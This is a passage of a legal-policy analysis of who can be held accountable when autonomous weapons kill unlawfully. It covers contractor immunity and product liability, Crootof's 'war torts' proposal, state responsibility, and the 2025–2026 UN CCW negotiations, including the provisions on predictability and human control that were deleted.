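Manufacturers have a defence of their own from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed in training, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. Under *Boyle*, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

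1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

Human Rights Watch expects armies to be so closely involved in designing autonomous weapons that their makers would almost always meet this test. This may overstate the manufacturers' protection, because the defence does not generally cover stock models or features that the specifications did not address. The judgment in *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction, the manufacturer still has to build it safely. An army can specify how reliably a weapon must recognise a surrender, but nobody specifies the millions of numerical weights in a neural network that produce the behaviour. A claimant could therefore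 argue that the software is more like the air conditioner than the hatch, and the manufacturer would reply that the army had tested and approved the finished product. Unpredictability helps the manufacturer meet the third condition, because a manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger it does not know about.

The makers of Aegis won on a broader ground. The Ninth Circuit held that in wartime nobody, including the companies that supply the weapons, owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs authorised force. A California court later protected the maker of a missile that had hit friendly forces on the Kuwait-Saudi border. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2015 that contractors were immune from claims arising from wartime activities.

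In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided on 22 April 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal law does not block a suit against a military contractor over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised, even in a war zone. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed on an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb there, partly with tools he did not need for his job, and killed five people. The explosion permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier, who sued Fluor, the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. An army investigation had found Fluor primarily responsible, but the lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combatant activities.

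*Hencely* concerned services on a base, and its opinions do not mention *Koohi*, so the rule that nobody owes a duty of care to a target may survive. But the Supreme Court reasoned that any wartime protection for contractors could extend only to conduct that can fairly be treated as the military's own. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* quotes a comment that contractors will now have to show "a close link between the challenged conduct and a specific federal policy". If the families of the Flight 655 victims sued today, the decision to fire would still be the navy's, but a programming error that the navy had never asked for would be harder to treat as the navy's own conduct.

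Justice Alito's dissent warned that such trials would drag commanders into court and might force the government to invoke the state secrets privilege. The government seems very likely to invoke it when the weapon is classified, and the privilege could then defeat some suits that immunity no longer blocks.

### Proving a defect

A claimant who got past these defences would still have to show that the weapon was defective, which autonomy makes harder. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a steering wheel that seizes up. American courts appear not to have applied this idea to software, on the ground that "nothing tangible is manufactured". They also often infer the defect from the failure, since brakes that work as designed do not fail. A civilian's death does not support the same inference, because the attack may have been lawful or the weapon may have worked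 exactly as a poor design specified.

A design defect is a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Some courts ask what ordinary consumers expect of the product, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the manufacturer could count the protection of its customer's own soldiers as a benefit, although IHL is concerned with civilians. The claimant would need expensive experts to describe a safer alternative, and a new kind of weapon may have nothing comparable. A claim that the manufacturer gave inadequate warnings would also be difficult, because everyone knows that weapons are dangerous and nobody can predict what this one will do wrong. Courts may also think that the proper defendant is the army that ordered a custom-built weapon, in which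 case the claimant would again face government immunity.

Some of these obstacles should shrink with time. As armies buy more such weapons, claimants will have more designs to compare. The European Union has already addressed the obstacle concerning software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a 2024 directive extends the definition of a product to software, for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. As of early December 2026, no court has therefore had to decide how it applies to a weapon built to an army's order. Even if it does apply, armies would keep their immunity because the directive governs companies, and a family would still have to explain why a weapon that killed someone was defective.

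### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault fund would avoid these obstacles, but Human Rights Watch objects that it would blame nobody and do little to deter. The group also thinks few governments would agree to one. It doubts that autonomous weapons are valuable enough to justify a fund, since societies usually set these up for things that are dangerous but useful.

The campaign's doubt that governments would pay for the harm these weapons do is odd, since governments unwilling to pay are hardly more likely to give the weapons up. Some governments already pay voluntarily for harm to civilians. Crootof cites a press report that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Human Rights Watch mentions such payments in a footnote and argues that they deter even less than a no-fault fund would,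 because the military makes them at its own discretion and accepts no legal fault.

In *War Torts*, Crootof goes further than a fund and proposes making states strictly liable for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons. A victim would not have to prove intent, recklessness or even negligence, though a state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly run an unreasonable risk. Domestic law already applies strict liability to some lawful but very dangerous activities, such as keeping dangerous animals. Strict liability also largely answers the worry about social value, because it puts the whole cost of the harm on whoever chose the activity, whereas a vaccine fund limits what the manufacturer has to pay and so encourages it to carry on.

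Strict liability also answers part of the objection about deterrence. A state that takes proper care pays nothing under a negligence rule, however often it uses the weapon, but under strict liability it pays whenever the weapon causes harm. This gives it a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully. That reason may be weak, because $32 million is trivial compared with the cost of two wars, and an army might treat payments on that scale as a running expense.

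### State responsibility

Much of the law Crootof needs already exists. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. States and tribunals regularly rely on them as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying compensation, and giving "satisfaction", such as acknowledging the breach or formally apologizing. It may also have to guarantee that it will not repeat the wrong. The articles do not distinguish civil from criminal responsibility.

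Attribution is the easy part. A state answers for what its armed forces do, and Crootof argues that it makes no difference whether one thinks of the machine as a weapon or as a soldier, because either way the state put it in the field. Breach is harder. In the last variant of the surrender case, everyone had taken proper care. If the rules of IHL require no more than that, the state could argue that it broke none of them, and then it would owe nothing even under strict liability. Crootof's later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), removes this difficulty by making states pay for lawful as well as unlawful harm to civilians, from any weapon. (Surrendering soldiers are not civilians, so they might need a rule of their own.)

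The articles also restrict who can bring a claim. An injured state can invoke another state's responsibility, and so can other states if the obligation protects a collective interest. The articles leave any individual rights to other rules, and Crootof (2023) writes in *Implementing War Torts* that existing mechanisms rarely give individual victims a right to compensation. A family therefore usually depends on its government, which may have political reasons to stay silent. Even a willing government needs a court that can hear the case, and the ICJ can do so only if both states consent. In 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof would like a treaty to create a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on victims' behalf.

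The families of Flight 655 eventually received money by this route. Iran began proceedings at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, though it said in its pleading that it had immediately announced its intention to compensate the families. In 1996 it settled for $61.8 million without admitting fault. Collecting the money took seven years and required a government willing to sue, even if assigning responsibility to a state may be as easy in theory as Human Rights Watch says.

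Human Rights Watch considers state responsibility insufficient for a different reason, which is that it punishes no particular offender. Crootof thinks that states refuse to admit fault mainly to avoid moral blame, and that they might accept liability for a "war tort" if it were clearly distinct from a war crime. She may well be right, but states would then accept her scheme because it condemns them less, and Human Rights Watch objects to that lack of condemnation.

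The law is therefore only a small part of the disagreement between Crootof and Human Rights Watch. Crootof agrees that there may be nobody to convict when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully and no human acted wilfully, and she does not expect existing domestic suits to fill the gap. If the state in the surrender case admitted a breach, apologised, paid every family in full and withdrew the munition from service, Crootof would consider that accountability. Human Rights Watch would still want to know which person or company would answer for the deaths. Evidence on whether armies that have to pay for their mistakes make fewer of them could in principle settle the dispute over deterrence, but not the one over retribution, because the two sides want different things from the law.

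## Accountability in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the UN term for weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. In 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a draft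 known as the rolling text. Because the mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same draft for three years.

### Two positions on the gap

In 2019, the CCW's parties agreed on eleven guiding principles, under which humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles also link accountability to a responsible chain of human command and control. But they are not binding, and they do not specify which human should answer, for what, or before which court.

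Campaigners think only new rules can settle the question of accountability. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition told the expert group that real accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control". According to a UN transcript, Mexico's delegate similarly argued that human control and accountability require people to understand these systems.

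The United States prefers guidelines to a treaty because it holds that international humanitarian law (IHL) already governs how wars are fought. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. On the group's last day, according to the UN transcript, Turkey's delegate was ready to accept the final report on the understanding that the elements did not "create new legal obligations".

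The American position is stronger on how armies must behave than on who can be punished. IHL already forbids killing soldiers who have surrendered, whatever the weapon. The obstacles to accountability are mostly the mental element that the International Criminal Court requires and the immunities that defeat civil suits. Even if the United States is right that armies need no new rules of conduct, the accountability gap would remain. These obstacles also weaken the campaigners' case, because a CCW protocol would not amend the court's statute or oblige American judges to hear a foreign family's claim.

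### Box V of the rolling text

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five sections called boxes, and Box V deals with accountability. All the wording was provisional. None of Box V's five paragraphs creates a new kind of liability, but three would make it easier to prove a case under existing law.

Paragraph 1 provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It applies throughout the weapon's life cycle, so it covers developers as well as commanders. But they are responsible only "in accordance with applicable international law", so paragraph 1 does not make a reckless commander liable if that law does not. The word "decisions" also leaves room for Human Rights Watch's objection that deciding to deploy a weapon is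 not the same as deciding to attack.

Paragraph 2 is stronger because under it states "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of LAWS, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. Read alone, it might oblige a state to punish recklessness if its criminal law did not already do so. However, it too has a qualifier, "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", which refers to duties that states already have, such as prosecuting grave breaches. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, from 1996, goes further by requiring states to impose penal sanctions on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. Box V has nothing so specific, and even the mines protocol would not cover a commander who was merely careless. The chain of command would still help a prosecutor, because it should identify who authorised the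 weapon's use and make it harder for operators and programmers to blame each other.

Under paragraph 3, states "should" provide interfaces that operators can understand, instructions on using the weapon, and training in what its autonomous functions can and cannot do. This is only a recommendation, but it may be the most useful paragraph for proving what a commander knew. An officer who was taught how often a munition fails to recognise a surrender cannot easily claim that he was unaware of the risk. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the paragraph on the grounds that users who understand a system can control it. But training can also help the defence. An officer who followed the instructions exactly will have evidence that he took proper care, and the question then becomes whether the people who wrote them were careless.

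Paragraph 4 requires states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. States already have essentially this duty. The wording is broad enough to cover a civilian programmer or a manufacturer, but only if their conduct violates international law, which is hard to show.

Paragraph 5 requires "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and for acting on them. An investigation soon after a strike could establish what the operator saw and what the weapon's software did, before people forget or data disappears. Such findings can also matter outside the army, as the one against the contractor did in *Hencely*. But paragraph 5 lets the army investigate itself, and does not require it to publish its findings or give them to the victims' families. Box V also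 contains nothing about compensation.

A provision in Box III might have done more for accountability than anything in Box V. It prohibits the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. If this rule were binding, a state would breach it as soon as it released a weapon it did not understand, whether or not a court could later convict anyone for the deaths. That would make state responsibility easier to establish, because breach is the hard part to prove.

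### What the experts deleted

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The draft it considered in the last session still included the central ideas of Box V. According to a UN transcript, Peru's delegate called the wording on machines and the responsible human chain of command "major achievements". That wording mostly restates existing law. Later deletions removed provisions that would have helped to show what a commander could foresee.

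*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compared the final report with a rolling text dated 5 June. It found that the June text required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of LAWS to a sufficient degree. Those four terms do not appear in the December text, so they were added during 2026, and the final report contains none of them. The final report also dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, which was already in the December text. It dropped a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself and a rule against significant changes to its mission without human approval.

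The delegates argued about most of this in open session. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham responded with definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that the systems still had to be predictable. Pakistan's argument was stronger because, as with Matthias's learning machines, knowing the odds is enough to make someone answerable, and a predictability requirement would have obliged states to work them out.

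Israel and the United States opposed the ban on unforeseeable effects for conflicting reasons. Israel's argument implied that the ban went beyond existing law. It said IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require the attacker to foresee the weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. The United States called the ban redundant because another provision already required states to use LAWS only in accordance with international law. Austria's delegate was puzzled by the late objections, since the provision had long been in the draft and no delegation had challenged it.

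The Washington Post, relying on documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had pressed for the deletions. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026) relays the Post's account that the two delegations revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and removed the requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. They also forced out a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A summary from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), adds that a reference to ethical considerations was also removed. It describes a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off, where the two countries each had about ten lawyers and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

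The Post's sources were anonymous, but on the day the group adopted the report, Le Poidevin had reported that both countries were proposing late deletions. The open debate shows that Israel, India and Turkey helped them.

Predictability matters to a prosecutor because commanders are less often guilty of recklessness when their army knows less about its weapons. Suppose tests of the munition in the valley had shown that it misclassifies one surrender in five at dusk, and the commander received the results but released it at dusk anyway. The prosecutor can show that he knew of an unjustified risk, which makes him reckless, and that is a crime under some of the laws discussed earlier. If nobody ran the tests, the commander can say that he had no reason to expect the deaths, and the prosecutor has to prove that he was aware of a risk that no one had measured.

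After the strike, a record of the munition's inputs and behaviour could show whether its sensor missed the raised hands or its software classified them as a threat. Without such a record, investigators may be unable to tell a programming error from a bad decision to deploy. The head of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo, who watched the sessions in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that the deletions weaken the basis for tracing what went wrong. Armies will still test their weapons and keep data for their own reasons, but the deletions remove an agreed standard by which a court or another state could have judged an army that failed to do so.

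Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. That view was reasonable as long as negotiations followed, since states could then have put the missing provisions back.

### The Review Conference

In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states voted on 29 October 2026 for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution could not oblige the CCW to act, and the vote somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need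 not be binding. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, is a better measure of that support.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened over the final days. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates were discussing an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and finally an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal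 was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by half past three.

The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They asked the expert group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group must elaborate the instrument by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty again at that stage.

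The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). On accountability, "watered-down" is more accurate, because an instrument that only codified existing law would do little more than paragraph 1 of Box V. States that want more could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the resulting treaty would not bind countries that refused to join.

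National rules matter more while the talks continue, and the American ones are changing. 谭 reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. By late September the government had not published a new version. The 2023 directive relies on human judgment in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and several of its provisions resemble those that the experts deleted in Geneva. The revision could affect criminal liability, because American military law punishes officers for neglecting their duties and the directive helps define those duties. If the new version dropped a check, an officer who skipped it might no longer be neglecting a duty.

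### Would human control close the gap?

Human control could close much of the gap, because it would put the decision to kill and the guilty state of mind back in the same person. How much it would close depends on what that person can see and do. In September 2025, Pakistan proposed distinguishing human judgment from human control, according to 한겨레21. Human judgment means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on those judgments by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Blaming an operator requires both. An operator who sees raised hands on a screen but cannot call off the munition lacks control. One who can call it off but sees only a coloured dot on a map lacks the information to judge whether to do so.

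A treaty could require an operator to watch live video from the munition over the valley and approve each attack. An operator who saw the soldiers surrender and still approved the strike would be as guilty as an infantryman who knowingly shot them. But she would be innocent if smoke hid their hands, as an infantryman would be, so the rule would leave the gap that already exists with human soldiers. A power to abort would be a weaker safeguard, since an operator who failed to use it would be guilty at most of an omission, which is harder to prosecute. The December rolling text is weaker still. It recommends that states be able to deactivate LAWS in time "and/or" build in a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a munition that nobody could recall would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour.

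Suppose that the operator has 20 seconds for each target, as the users of Lavender reportedly did, and that the software is usually right. If she approves an unlawful strike, an international court would probably acquit her, because she trusted the software and did not know that the target was wrong. The accountability gap would remain, though the state could say that a human had approved the attack. Her own army might punish her for carelessness instead, but her superiors chose the software and set the pace, so she would be blamed for conditions that she could not change. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish an officer for a machine's decisions, and punishing a lower-ranking operator would be unfair in the same way. It would also be worse than Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, because a general can refuse to sign that.

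The risk of a scapegoat is therefore real, but it is an argument against nominal control, not the *meaningful* control campaigners ask for. States could reduce the risk by making senior commanders answer for the conditions of supervision, including how many targets each operator reviews and how long she has for each. The December text contains some of the necessary provisions, recommending understandable interfaces, limits on the number of engagements, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The limit on engagements is one of the provisions the experts later deleted.

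A strict requirement of meaningful human control is also very close to the ban that Human Rights Watch called for in 2015, since a weapon under such control is by definition not fully autonomous. It would close the accountability gap by keeping fully autonomous weapons out of use. States that oppose a ban therefore have reason to want a looser requirement, and the December text's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" could be loose enough to satisfy them. A commander who chose the valley, the hour and the type of target might meet it without watching the attack. In the final session, Portugal and Pakistan defended the phrase "human judgement and control" against the alternative "control and human judgement", in which the control need not be human. According to 한겨레21, the United States and others succeeded in removing "human control".

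The final report's definition of LAWS creates another problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Someone who taps "approve" every 20 seconds arguably intervenes, however little she understands, so an army might escape rules on LAWS by adding a token supervisor. Human Rights Watch's definition avoids this by counting weapons with ineffective supervision as fully autonomous. EJIL: Talk! also points out that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that make up the "system" may change with the circumstances and may be impossible to determine in advance. Unless an army then decides before each attack who is operating the system, it will be unclear who is at the end of the responsible chain of command.
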